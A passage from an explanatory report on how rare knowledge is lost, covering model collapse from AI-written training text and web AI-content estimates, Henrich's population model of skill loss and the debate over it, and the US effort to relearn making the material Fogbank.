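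This works only where a reliable test exists. Sheen and Zhou write that language models can be checked in practice by comparing their answers with known ones, running their code, or having a more capable AI model judge their output. The judge is also an AI model, so it may lack the same rare facts. In the pressure-vessel specialty, a program can check the arithmetic in a stress calculation, but only an experiment or a record of one can show that a formula fails above 400 °C.

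Training on answers that pass a check can also reduce variety. Le cites earlier findings that repeated self-improvement narrows a model's output even when the answers stay correct. A model could lose a second valid way to solve a problem while its pass rate rises. Gains from a scoring system may not last, either. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports mathematical reasoning experiments in which models that trained on the same number of high-scoring answers each round first improved and then got worse. Increasing the number each round generally gave steadier gains, although extensive training still caused some decline.

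### Filters that prefer typical text

Many filters keep text that resembles other good text, without testing whether it is true. Rare knowledge often lacks that resemblance, so these filters can remove it. Le compared several filters on the Darwin lineages by generating twice as much text as needed and keeping half.

| What the filter keeps | Rare words left after 12 generations | Growth in perplexity |
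|---|---|---|
| A random half | 20% | 7.7 times |
| Text that the model itself finds likely | 24% | 7.9 times |
| Text that a model of human prose finds likely | 2% | 11.2 times |
| Text whose short phrases match human text | 3% | 107.5 times |
| Text with more rare words | 56% | 12.3 times |

Random selection did no more damage than having no filter, but two of the filters that used human text as a standard removed almost every rare word. Favouring rare words kept more of them but also kept garbled sentences, because errors are rare too. Selecting text by the model's own probabilities made little difference in this simple word-counting model but a large difference in OPT-125m. Keeping the text that OPT-125m rated most probable left 5 per cent of the rare words after ten generations, while keeping a random half left 57 per cent.

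A narrow standard can even undo the benefit of keeping old data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines institutions, such as hospitals, that can compare synthetic records only with those of their own patients. In its formal model, each round adds to the pool the generated examples closest to a local ideal. The pool's average moves towards that ideal and its variance falls towards zero. The original records stay in the pool but become a vanishing share of it. In the paper's experiments, combining the standards of several institutions without exchanging records reduced the loss.

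Removing AI-written text before training is another option, but it can also remove valuable human work. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) developed a score for how much synthetic text a corpus contains. They tested it on legal documents, clinical notes and computer code because people write these in a repetitive way that can resemble AI output. A simple threshold produced four times the intended number of false alarms, which better calibration largely corrected. In their small training test, synthetic text did not reduce accuracy, but removing more text than was actually synthetic carried a risk. Technical standards are also repetitive, so a badly calibrated filter might remove the documents that inspectors need.

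### How much of the web is AI-written?

The most thorough estimate so far is that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2019. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English ones. They used pages from before 2022, when AI text was scarce, to help estimate false alarms, and texts of known origin to help estimate how much AI text the detectors missed. They corrected the totals for these errors and weighted them to represent the whole crawl.

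This is more than double the tenth that Bestvater and colleagues found in July 2026. A likely reason is that Bestvater's team counted pages where one detector found significant signs of AI authorship, whereas the higher figure includes edited text and corrects for missed cases. Language does not explain the difference, since Bestvater's team looked only at English pages, and Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on those than on pages in other languages.

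Both figures cover all pages, old and new, whereas Dolezal and colleagues' 35 per cent covered only new websites. Visokay and colleagues also describe research by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that AI's share of new English articles rose sharply and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if AI's share of new pages stops growing, its share of all pages can keep rising as new pages join or replace older ones. AI's share of all pages grew by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025 to August 2026, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. At the more recent pace, it would pass half in late 2029.

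The increase is uneven. About 27.5 per cent of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, contained AI text, compared with 11.6 per cent on the most central ones, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used two detectors, set to flag at most 1 per cent of articles from before March 2022, and estimated that 4.36 per cent of new English articles in August 2024 contained significant AI text. Those articles tended to have fewer references. Developers who give more weight to central sites can therefore train on a smaller share of AI text than the web average, but much specialist knowledge may be on the small sites they neglect.

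### Why rising scores do not settle the matter

Developers already combine several of these remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues describe how they keep old text, add new text and improve their filtering. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third generation on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that the leading laboratories have already collected human text from before AI writing became common. K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus is about 45 per cent synthetic, close to the 50 per cent at which Turgeman and Tirer's estimates begin to slow down. But the theorem assumes an unlabelled mixture, which fits web text better than it fits synthetic tokens that developers generated themselves, because developers can identify those tokens and weight them accordingly.

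Frontier models have kept improving on broad benchmarks as the amount of AI text has grown. This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI text on the web would soon make new models useless, but much weaker evidence about rare knowledge. On a test with 990 questions on common knowledge and ten on rare facts, an old model might get 80 per cent of the common questions and five of the rare ones right, scoring 79.7 per cent. A new model that got 90 per cent of the common questions and none of the rare ones right would score 89.1 per cent. The score could therefore rise by more than nine points even though the new model missed all five rare facts the old one knew.

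Models may be getting better at rare facts too, since larger models trained on more human text have more chances to learn them. A broad score cannot distinguish this possibility from the one in the example. It also mixes the effects of synthetic text with those of more computing power and better training. To isolate the effect on rare knowledge, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the AI-written web text and one without, and compare them on facts that appear only a few times in human sources.

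Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2025 that, to their knowledge, research on how data accumulate had dealt only with average error, not other kinds of collapse. Le's word counts have since begun to cover those other kinds, but only for small models.

### What archives and old weights can keep

An archive of human text is the best protection for rare knowledge that people have already written down. Developers can return to it even after many generations of models have degraded, and give neglected documents extra weight in training. If only two conference papers mention the limits of a formula, developers can still recover that knowledge as long as the papers survive and can be found.

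Old weights contain only what the model learned from its training text, so they are a poorer source than the text itself, but they can still restore lost words, as they did in Le's OPT-125m lineages. In Wu and colleagues' theory, a model that never updates is likewise a stable source for other models. It keeps its original errors and gaps but does not acquire new ones through copying.

Both kinds of store go out of date. If 5 per cent of the facts in a field change with each generation of models, only about 60 per cent of what a perfect archive contains will still be true after ten generations. If 20 per cent change, only about 11 per cent will. The stores also lack new knowledge. When Le completely replaced the source text between generations, 56 per cent of the rare words in the new text had not appeared in the old, so no copy of the old text could have supplied them.

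If a manufacturer introduces a new alloy in 2030, an archive that closed in 2022 will contain no measurements of how the alloy cracks. A model might predict some of the alloy's behaviour from known physics, but a person or an automated laboratory will have to test the metal to check the prediction.

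## Why would a small community lose difficult skills?

Testing a new alloy takes skills that each generation of engineers learns from the one before, and most learners end up less skilled than their teacher. A large community can make up for this, because a few of its many learners will become better than their teacher. A small community may have no such learner, so its skills can decline even if everyone in it is able, hard-working and taught by the best person available.

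Henrich (2004) turned this idea into a formal model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. His motivating case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people 200 km to the north had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Archaeologists disagree about how much the Tasmanians had lost, but the model rests on assumptions about learning, so we can examine it without settling that dispute.

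### Copying the best person

Suppose a single score measures how well each person does some task, such as reading a noisy ultrasound trace. In every generation, N learners find the most skilled person of the previous generation, the demonstrator, and try to copy what that person does. Two numbers describe how well they manage:

- The copying loss, α, is how far a typical learner falls short of the demonstrator.
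- The spread, β, is how widely the learners' results vary. Learners guess, misremember and experiment in different ways, and occasionally one of them ends up better than the demonstrator.

Henrich assumes that the learners' scores follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its peak is α below the demonstrator's score. The long tail pulls the average above the peak by 0.577 × β, where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve.

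The change in average skill from one generation to the next is a gain minus a loss:

1. The best of N people is above the average by β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. By copying that person, learners aim higher than the average by this amount.
2. The learners' own average then falls short of the demonstrator by α − 0.577β.

Subtracting the second from the first gives Henrich's main result:

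change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this change is zero. Solving for N gives the critical population, below which average skill declines:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

For example, suppose the demonstrator scores 100, α is 35 and β is 5. The most common score among the learners is then 65, their average is about 68, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of beating the demonstrator. With 616 learners, the best scores 100 on average, so the next generation's demonstrator is as good as this one. With 300, the best scores about 96, and with 100, about 91. The next generation copies that weaker demonstrator and falls short by the same margin, so a community of 100 learners loses about nine points every generation. With 5,000 learners, the best scores about 110, so skill rises.

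### How many learners a skill needs

The critical population depends only on the ratio of α to β.

| α/β | Chance that a given learner beats the demonstrator | Critical population (N*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 83 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 616 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 |

Each increase of 1 in the ratio of α to β multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7, so a 10% error in a ratio of 7 is enough to double or halve that number. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate α and β by having people learn to make ancient tools.

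The reverse calculation, from the number of learners to the hardest skill they can sustain, is much less sensitive to error. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He excluded children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gave about 1,000 learners. He then excluded the fifth who were probably too old to take up new practices, which left 800, enough to sustain a ratio of about 7.3. Henrich notes that genetic evidence suggests the figure of 4,000 may be too low, but doubling the number of learners would raise the ratio only to about 8.

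N is the number of people who are trying to learn the skill and can learn from one another. It can be much smaller than the whole population, as in Tasmania, or larger than a single community if the community's members often meet learners from elsewhere. In the pressure-vessel specialty, N for reading ultrasound traces would be the number of people now learning to read them, perhaps a few dozen, rather than the 300 experts in the field.

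The formula also implies that variety among learners helps a community keep a skill. If α stays at 35 but β falls from 5 to 4, the critical population rises from 616 to about 3,500. Training that makes everyone's results more alike, without bringing them closer to the demonstrator's, would therefore make a skill harder to keep. How AI changes α or β is a separate question.

### Why hard skills go first

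Suppose a community shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000. The table shows how average skill changes per generation, in multiples of β, for an easier and a harder skill.

| Skill | 5,000 learners | 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier (α/β = 7) | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Harder (α/β = 9) | +0.1 | −1.5 |

The community keeps getting better at the easier skill, though more slowly, while it loses the harder one. Henrich's example starts with 4,000 learners, and he says the harder skill still improves slowly at that size. But under the formula, that skill needs 4,550 learners to avoid decline, so it would already be declining slightly.

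A skill is "hard" in this sense if it is hard to copy, which is different from being hard to do. Henrich compares making bone-tipped arrows in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, with diving for shellfish in Tasmania. Making an arrow took 14 steps, seven tools and ten materials, and small mistakes could ruin it. The Tasmanian women who dived in cold water needed strength and long practice, but a diver probably gained less from watching an exceptional diver than an arrow-maker did from watching an exceptional arrow-maker.

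Henrich expects a community in decline to settle on simpler techniques that it can pass on reliably. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people could instead practise more, which would reduce the copying loss, or accept poorer results. In their example, a village whose nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100 might keep using nets, especially if it has fewer people to feed. The formula thus describes what happens if people do nothing to compensate. Extra practice, however, helps only if learners have time for it.

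### Do learners copy the best person?

Henrich's model assumes that every learner copies the most skilled person. In reality, few learners can find that person, and fewer can study with them. Henrich chose this assumption because it makes decline less likely. If skills decline even under it, they should decline faster when people learn from someone less skilled.

That argument shows that a skill can be lost, but not that a shrinking population is the cause. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) simulated learners who first copied a parent and then could learn from another adult. When they chose that adult at random, the size of the community made almost no difference to how difficult a skill it could sustain, except in very small groups. When they preferred adults with typical skill, size made no difference. A large community has more outstanding people, but this does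 not help if learners are no more likely to copy them than anyone else. Even when learners favoured skilled adults, communities of 250 and 1,000 sustained skills of about the same difficulty.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that purely random copying is a special case. Henrich's original paper had already considered a mixture, in which learners copy the most skilled person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the original formula by p, so skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same.

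This version of the formula wrongly implies that children lose nothing when they copy a parent. If they lose as much as other learners do, only those who copy the best person have a realistic chance of matching that person. The number of such learners then has to reach N*, which raises the population threshold. If half of all learners copy the best person, a skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 1,230 learners in total instead of 616.

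The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small-scale societies in which most skills pass from parent to child. Henrich and colleagues answer that people typically learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is visibly better, especially where skill varies a lot. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people preferred to copy the successful rather than the majority when some options clearly gave better results. Their account seems to fit professions in which results are easy to see reasonably well. It fits less well where even colleagues struggle to tell who is best, as they might with inspectors whose mistakes come to light 20 years later.

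Learners may also know only a few possible teachers. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) used a formal model with realistically small networks and found that total population had little effect on the skill level eventually reached. The size of each learner's network and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more. A larger population could reach that level faster because it produced more innovations, but this effect was small unless innovation was very rare. A field with thousands of learners who never meet anyone outside their own firm might therefore sustain little more skill than a much smaller field.

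### How rare are exceptional learners?

The results also depend on how often learners do far better than average. Henrich tried a second distribution, the logistic, and got nearly the same curve. Vaesen replaced the Gumbel with a normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, which makes exceptional results rarer. Shrinking a community still lowered the difficulty of the skills it could sustain, but by less. If a community shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000, the average shortfall it can withstand drops by 1.6 times β in Henrich's version, but by only about 0.6 times β with a bell curve of the same variance.

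The critical population changes far more. A skill that needs 616 learners under Henrich's assumption would need about two million under a bell curve with the same variance and average shortfall. This is because someone has to match the demonstrator, which on a bell curve would take a learner five standard deviations above the average. Henrich's finding that smaller populations are more likely to lose difficult skills is therefore much more reliable than any specific population size his model gives.

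Henrich and colleagues defend the Gumbel distribution because repeatedly picking the best person tends to produce it. This is a good reason to expect the best score in each generation to follow that distribution, but the formula also depends on the scores of all the other learners. Vaesen calls the distribution's real shape an open empirical question.

### Skills whose parts depend on one another

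Henrich's formal model treats skill as a single score that can fall gradually, but in many real procedures one changed step can spoil the rest. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) represented a skill as a list of steps, each done in one of two ways, and varied how many other steps each one depended on. When steps depend on many others, improving one can make the whole procedure worse.

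In one study, researchers simulated communities of 10 and 500 people for 100 generations. Learners were more likely to choose a skilled demonstrator but did not always find the best one. The larger community did better at simpler skills, but it lost its consistent advantage as skills involved more steps and those steps depended more on one another. In two of the settings where this happened, the researchers also tried larger communities, and even 10,000 people did no better than 10.

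This happened partly because copying became unstable. With 50 steps and a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, about 40 per cent of learners change at least one step. In an entangled skill, such a change can undo most of what the demonstrator achieved. The best people also became harder to pick out, because their results differed less from everyone else's. When Querbes and colleagues let every learner find the single best person, the larger community kept its advantage in most cases.

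Henrich and colleagues see that last result as support for the original theory. They add that in much of the range tested, copying errors were so damaging that learners ended up with a practically random version of the skill. It is hard to see how any community could have developed such a skill in the first place. The objection is fair for the extreme cases, but many working procedures probably fall somewhere in between. For those, a checklist that prevents a single wrong step might protect the skill better than another hundred learners.

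### A ceiling instead of endless decline

In Henrich's formula, skill rises or falls by the same amount every generation, without end. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, argues that this leaves out how much each newcomer has to learn before adding anything, which grows as a field's knowledge accumulates. Mesoudi cites research by the economist Benjamin Jones on Nobel laureates and notable inventors, whose most productive age rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Jones attributed the change to longer training.

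Mesoudi therefore made the copying loss grow in proportion to the skill already accumulated:

change in average skill = −α × (current average skill) + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill now rises until the loss cancels the gain, and stops at a ceiling:

highest sustainable skill = β(0.577 + ln N) / α

With Mesoudi's values of 0.2 for α and 0.05 for β, a community of 100 learners levels off at a skill of about 1.30. If it shrinks to ten, skill falls by a little under half and levels off at about 0.72. As Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* points out, Henrich's version has no lower limit, even though skill cannot fall below zero.

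Under Henrich's formula, a community just below the critical population loses the skill slowly but completely. Under Mesoudi's, every loss of learners lowers the level of skill that the community can maintain, and there is no critical population. But where a task has a minimum standard, even a small decline could leave the community unable to do it. For example, an inspector who finds only 60 per cent of dangerous cracks still has some skill, but too little to do the job.

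Mesoudi also simulated individuals who had a fixed amount of effort to spend over a lifetime. They first copied a sequence of techniques, each of which depended on the one before, and spent any remaining effort on finding the next. Eventually copying used up all the effort and progress stopped. Larger communities reached a higher level, but extra people stopped helping at about 100 when learners could pick the best available version of each technique, and at about 1,000 when they copied everything, flaws included, from the most successful person. These limits reflect Mesoudi's choice of 100 possible versions of each technique, so they are not estimates for any real field. Inventions that reduced the effort needed to learn or innovate allowed faster growth, but progress still eventually stopped because learning always took some effort.

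### How this differs from loss by chance

Chance can also remove a skill from a small community. Suppose only five people can polish a steel specimen without hiding the cracks, and each has an even chance of finding an apprentice. The probability that none of them does is about 3 per cent. If that happened, the skill would disappear, even if any apprentice would have learned it perfectly. The same neutral drift removes rare facts from a lineage of AI models.

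Drift can remove any skill that few people know, whether it is easy or hard, and can do so within a single generation. Copying loss affects skills that are hard to pass on, even if every member of the community practises them, and it shows up first as work that gets gradually worse.

Reinvention helps against drift but much less against copying loss. If a community lost an easy skill by accident, one inventive person can bring it back and others will pick it up. If it lost a hard skill because it had too few learners, each new generation of pupils will fall short of its teachers, and the skill will fade again. Henrich uses this difference to argue that drift alone cannot explain why useful tools stayed absent from Tasmania for thousands of years.

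A larger community has some protection against both. Henrich and colleagues cite a formal model by Lehmann and others in which larger populations kept more skills even when people copied at random. Vaesen's finding that population size hardly matters under random copying therefore applies to how good people are at one skill, not to how many skills a community has.

The remedies differ too. If all five experts retired without an apprentice, a film of someone polishing a specimen could preserve the method, provided a beginner could learn it from the film. The film reduces copying loss only as far as it brings learners closer to the expert's standard. A beginner who watches it may still not know how hard to press.

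## Does the evidence link population size to skill?

Under Henrich's formal model, a community that loses learners should keep its easy skills and gradually lose its hard ones. Researchers have looked for this pattern in Tasmanian archaeology, the toolkits of small-scale societies and laboratory groups. They have found it often enough to take it seriously, but not in every case.

### What the Tasmanians lost

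Bone tools are the clearest evidence of a decline. Henrich reports that Tasmanians made them at least 18,000 years ago, thousands of years before the sea cut the island off. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from about 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago, and no European visitor described one.

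The evidence for other losses is weaker. Fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago. Fish bones then became rarer and vanished by 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused to eat fish. Henrich notes that the old fish bones may instead have come from the guts of seals that people had butchered. But seal bones continue into the later layers, where there are no fish bones, which counts against this explanation. Henrich also infers that the Tasmanians lost warm clothing, because some of the vanished bone tools were probably for making clothes, and Europeans met people who wore loose wallaby skins and grease in a cool climate.

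Even a complete record from Tasmania alone could not show that a shortage of learners caused the losses, because the environment was also changing and there is no comparable island that stayed joined to the mainland.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost skills much faster. In the first half of the nineteenth century they stopped making kayaks and bows, apparently after an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how. They took up both again in the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island reached them. The loss looks more like the chance death of a few experts than the slow decline in Henrich's formula. Still, the survivors did not reinvent the kayak in the decades before the Baffin Island Inuit arrived.

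### Counting tools

Anthropologists compare many societies to avoid relying on evidence from a single island. They count the kinds of tools each society uses to get food and the distinct parts in each tool, then check whether larger populations have more kinds of tools or tools with more parts.

In 2010, Kline and Boyd compared population size with the fishing and shore-gathering tools of ten groups in Oceania. The larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts on average, according to *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013). Ten groups from one region are a limited sample, so Collard's team made the same comparison across 40 farming and herding societies from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. They included every tool for producing or preparing food, even those for scaring birds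 off the fields.

Population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts. Both figures are based on logarithms, so growth from 1,000 people to 2,000 counts the same as from 100,000 to 200,000, much as it does in Henrich's formula. When the team added rainfall and temperature to the analysis, because they affect how likely food is to run out, population was still the only factor with a significant effect.

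Collard's team had found no such effect of population in an earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, though temperature and the productivity of the local plants did matter. Collard and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. The risk of hunger may shape hunter-gatherers' tools more than farmers'. Hunter-gatherers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would protect small groups. Or population may start to matter only above roughly 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the sample. Henrich's formula does not predict such a threshold, because each doubling of the number of learners should add the same amount of skill, however few there were to begin with.

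### The dispute of 2016

Vaesen and colleagues also disputed this evidence in their paper questioning Henrich's assumptions about learning. They argued that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mined ochre, and taught their children a large repertoire of songs and dances. If the Tasmanians had been losing their hardest skills, they should not have dropped one of their easiest and kept all these.

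They also counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only two supported the link, Kline and Boyd's and the study of 40 societies. In four of the other six, environmental risk was the only factor that correlated with more complex tools.

Vaesen and colleagues doubted even the two positive results, because larger societies tend to have more specialists and neither study had controlled for specialisation. A full-time blacksmith gets far more practice than a farmer who occasionally mends a hoe, so a large society could have better tools even though fewer of its people were learning each skill.

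Henrich and eight co-signers replied in a letter later that year. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. In a footnote, they added that a tool has to be considered along with the whole set of skills it belongs to. If Tasmanians used bone points to make fitted clothes, for example, they may have lost a much harder craft along with the points. The prediction would then hold, but the evidence that they made such clothes is indirect.

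The reply was stronger on the eight studies. Henrich and colleagues pointed out that three of the six negative ones used the same or very similar data, and said that another contained no empirical test. They also objected to the population figures, because the theory concerns the number of people who share know-how, and a count of one local group may badly understate that number. One of the negative studies treated nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups in western North America as separate populations, but Shoshone groups intermarried, formed alliances for raiding and met for rituals every year. Several other peoples in the same study used a common shell currency.

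The population counts were also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues found 15 Californian communities with solid census figures published by another researcher. The source used in most of the negative studies agreed with those figures for only one community. It listed 360 North Foothills Yokuts, for instance, while the census figure was 3,900. Studies using counts with errors that large could easily miss a real effect.

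Collard and colleagues had already answered part of this in 2013. Their study of 40 societies used the same kind of rough headcount and still found an effect, so poor headcounts could not explain why the hunter-gatherer study had found none. Henrich and colleagues responded that the 40 were mostly whole peoples with their own languages and territories, several of them on islands, so a headcount came closer to the number of people who shared know-how. This is plausible, but to test it properly, researchers would have to measure contact between groups and then see whether it predicts their tools. Kline and Boyd's study, which Henrich and colleagues single out for its care on this point, had only ten groups.

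The reply also brought in evidence that the critics had left out. In Polynesia, languages with more speakers gained new words faster, and languages with fewer speakers lost words faster. Larger cities produce more patents. In a field study, Bell measured how well women in Tonga learned an unfamiliar weaving technique. Their results followed the Gumbel distribution that Henrich's formula assumes, with its long tail of exceptional learners. Bell also estimated the copying loss and the spread, and concluded that the skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough. The technique had already died out in Tonga once, after European contact, and people began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. A study of one craft in one country is not enough to establish which distribution is right in general, but the theory had lacked measurements of this kind.

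Both sides conceded more than their tone suggests. Henrich and colleagues wrote that nobody expects population to be the only factor that matters. They agreed that specialisation plays a key part, though they see it as both a result and a cause of accumulating skills. Vaesen and colleagues accepted that the Tasmanians had stopped making bone points, and they described the link between population and complexity as inconsistent rather than absent. They also admitted that some tests had failed to support environmental risk, the best-supported rival explanation.

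One of the critics went further the following year. In *Complexity and technological evolution*, Vaesen and Houkes (2017) argued that the few available datasets are too unrepresentative to show even whether technology generally grows more complex over the generations. If so, the studies that found no effect of population size rest on weak data, as do those that found one.

### Groups in the laboratory

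Experimenters can set the size of a group and prevent outside contact, which avoids much of the dispute over population estimates. In 2013 Maxime Derex and three co-authors showed groups of different sizes how to make two virtual tools, a simple arrowhead that earned a low reward and a fishing net that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Between attempts, players could see one another's scores and choose one person's work to study. According to Henrich and colleagues, small groups were much more likely than large ones to fall back on the simple tool and permanently lose the ability to make the complex one. Henrich had proposed a similar loss for Tasmania, but in the experiment group size was the only difference.

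In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues tested chains of learners on image editing in one experiment and knot-tying in another. Learners with access to five demonstrators preserved more of the skill than those with one. They could see each demonstrator's score, and most of them concentrated on the best demonstrator.

The scores matter a great deal. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 students make paper planes and measured how far they flew. In each of eight generations, learners were shown one, two or four planes from the generation before. They had to look at every plane, good or bad, for the same length of time. Other students worked alone and built eight planes each.

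| Condition | Change in flight distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| Working alone, eight attempts | +1.38 m |
| One demonstrator | +1.21 m |
| Two demonstrators | +0.22 m |
| Four demonstrators | −0.23 m |

The changes with two and four demonstrators were too small to distinguish from zero. Learners in those conditions had better planes to copy, since the best of four first-generation planes flew further than a typical single plane, and they tended to copy the planes that flew further. But judges who compared photographs of planes from successive generations found that these learners copied less accurately. Fay's team suspects that four planes were more than the learners could hold in mind. In terms of Henrich's formula, extra demonstrators raised the target but also increased the copying loss, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

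Martens objected in a published letter that people outside a laboratory study those with a high reputation and ignore the rest. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues agreed in their *Reply to Martens* that this could let large groups do better, and pointed out that large groups had done better in the experiments where learners could choose whom to copy by score. They had deliberately removed that choice to isolate the effect of group size. Their results are therefore compatible with Derex's. More demonstrators help learners who can tell who is good before they start copying, and can hinder learners who can't.

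In a more recent experiment, reported in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), Derex, Edmiston and colleagues gave 570 students a computer game in which they combined materials into tools, used those tools to make better ones, and eventually built totem poles. Groups of four scored higher than pairs, as the theory predicts, but their members often repeated one another's work. In groups of four, only 34 per cent of the combinations a player tried were new to the group, compared with 45 per cent in pairs.

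### Why connection matters as well as numbers

A small community that meets outsiders can learn indirectly from everyone those outsiders have learned from. For example, the traditional sledges of the Khanty of Siberia broke down under the strain of being towed by snowmobiles. Henrich and colleagues describe how one man built a stronger sledge by borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn ones, and how the design then spread between communities through relatives. Solving the problem required having seen a Russian sledge rather than having a larger Khanty population.

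In a simulation model by Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), more movement between groups raises skill in much the same way as denser population does. This makes the prehistoric evidence harder to interpret. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that Europe's population was at a low point when complex tools and art appeared there, which seems to contradict the theory linking population size to skill. Henrich and colleagues reply that genes are a poor guide here, because isolation between groups reduces skill but preserves genetic variety, which can make a population look large.

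Too much contact can hold a group back, however. Derex and colleagues report, in the review that opens their 2024 paper, that laboratory groups accumulate more when their members are only partly connected. In 2016, Derex and Boyd compared fully and partly connected groups of the same size. When all the players could see each other's work, they copied whoever was ahead and soon had much the same solutions. Players in partly connected groups kept different solutions going and combined them to reach some that no fully connected group found.

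Connection therefore spreads good methods to people who could not have invented them, but it can also end the search for better ones too early. Some contact is clearly better than none, as the Polar Inuit found. Beyond that, the best amount probably depends on whether a field mainly needs to preserve a known method or to find a new one.

### From toolmakers to a literate profession

Most of these results come from societies without writing or from students who spent about an hour on a task. A profession such as pressure-vessel inspection has manuals, examinations, full-time specialists and colleagues abroad, and each of these changes what the results imply for it.

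Writing should help, and Fay's team suggests that it relieves the load on memory that seems to have been too much for the paper-plane makers. But the totem-pole experiment shows that even an almost ideal written record has limits. The computer saved the recipe for every successful tool and passed the full list to the next player, and real manuals are seldom as complete. By the fourth generation, newcomers still spent 8.7 minutes of their 25-minute session remaking what their predecessors had discovered. Players who came back for a fourth session and worked from their own lists needed only 3.2 minutes, though they had more to remake. The list also left out failed combinations, so newcomers could not learn from them.

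Specialisation makes headcounts less informative. Vaesen and colleagues' blacksmith example shows how practice can make up for a small number of learners. In the totem-pole game, players who returned for four sessions likewise scored higher than groups of four with the same total playing time. A field might therefore get more from a few people who stay for decades than from many who leave after two years. It would also lose more each time one of them retired, since even a newcomer who inherits a perfect list has to develop the skill of using it.

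Professions also differ in how easily a learner can tell who is good. A beginner in competitive programming can identify the best people by their results, as the players in the fishing-net experiment could. An apprentice inspector may not be able to, which makes them more like the students with four paper planes. Having more teachers may not help that apprentice much unless someone can first tell them which ones to copy.

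None of the studies estimates how many people a modern field needs. The societies in the toolkit studies ranged from under a hundred people to tens of millions, but those figures count whole populations, not the learners of any one skill. The evidence does suggest that if a field shrinks, its hardest skills are at more risk than its easy ones, and that the risk is greater if its members are cut off from others or cannot tell who does the work well.

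## What happens to a modern field when its experts go?

Modern fields write down far more than any community of toolmakers could remember, so losing their experts should do less harm. Engineers who have had to restart a process from old documents have usually succeeded, but it took them years, partly because nobody had recorded some of the details.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that US submarines carry. The United States made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, the NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost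 all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

The NNSA recognised the risk and made a sensible plan. The agency would open a new plant in March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, engineers would practise in the pilot plant and the agency would look into a substitute that was easier to make.

The agency carried out little of this plan. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because the site in Tennessee had not built a manufacturing facility for 30 years and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Funding for the pilot plant ran out in 2003, and only part of it was restored the next year. The agency dropped the substitute early on because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It had warned in a review of an earlier warhead programme that "we did it before so we can do it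 again" is often wrong.

In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

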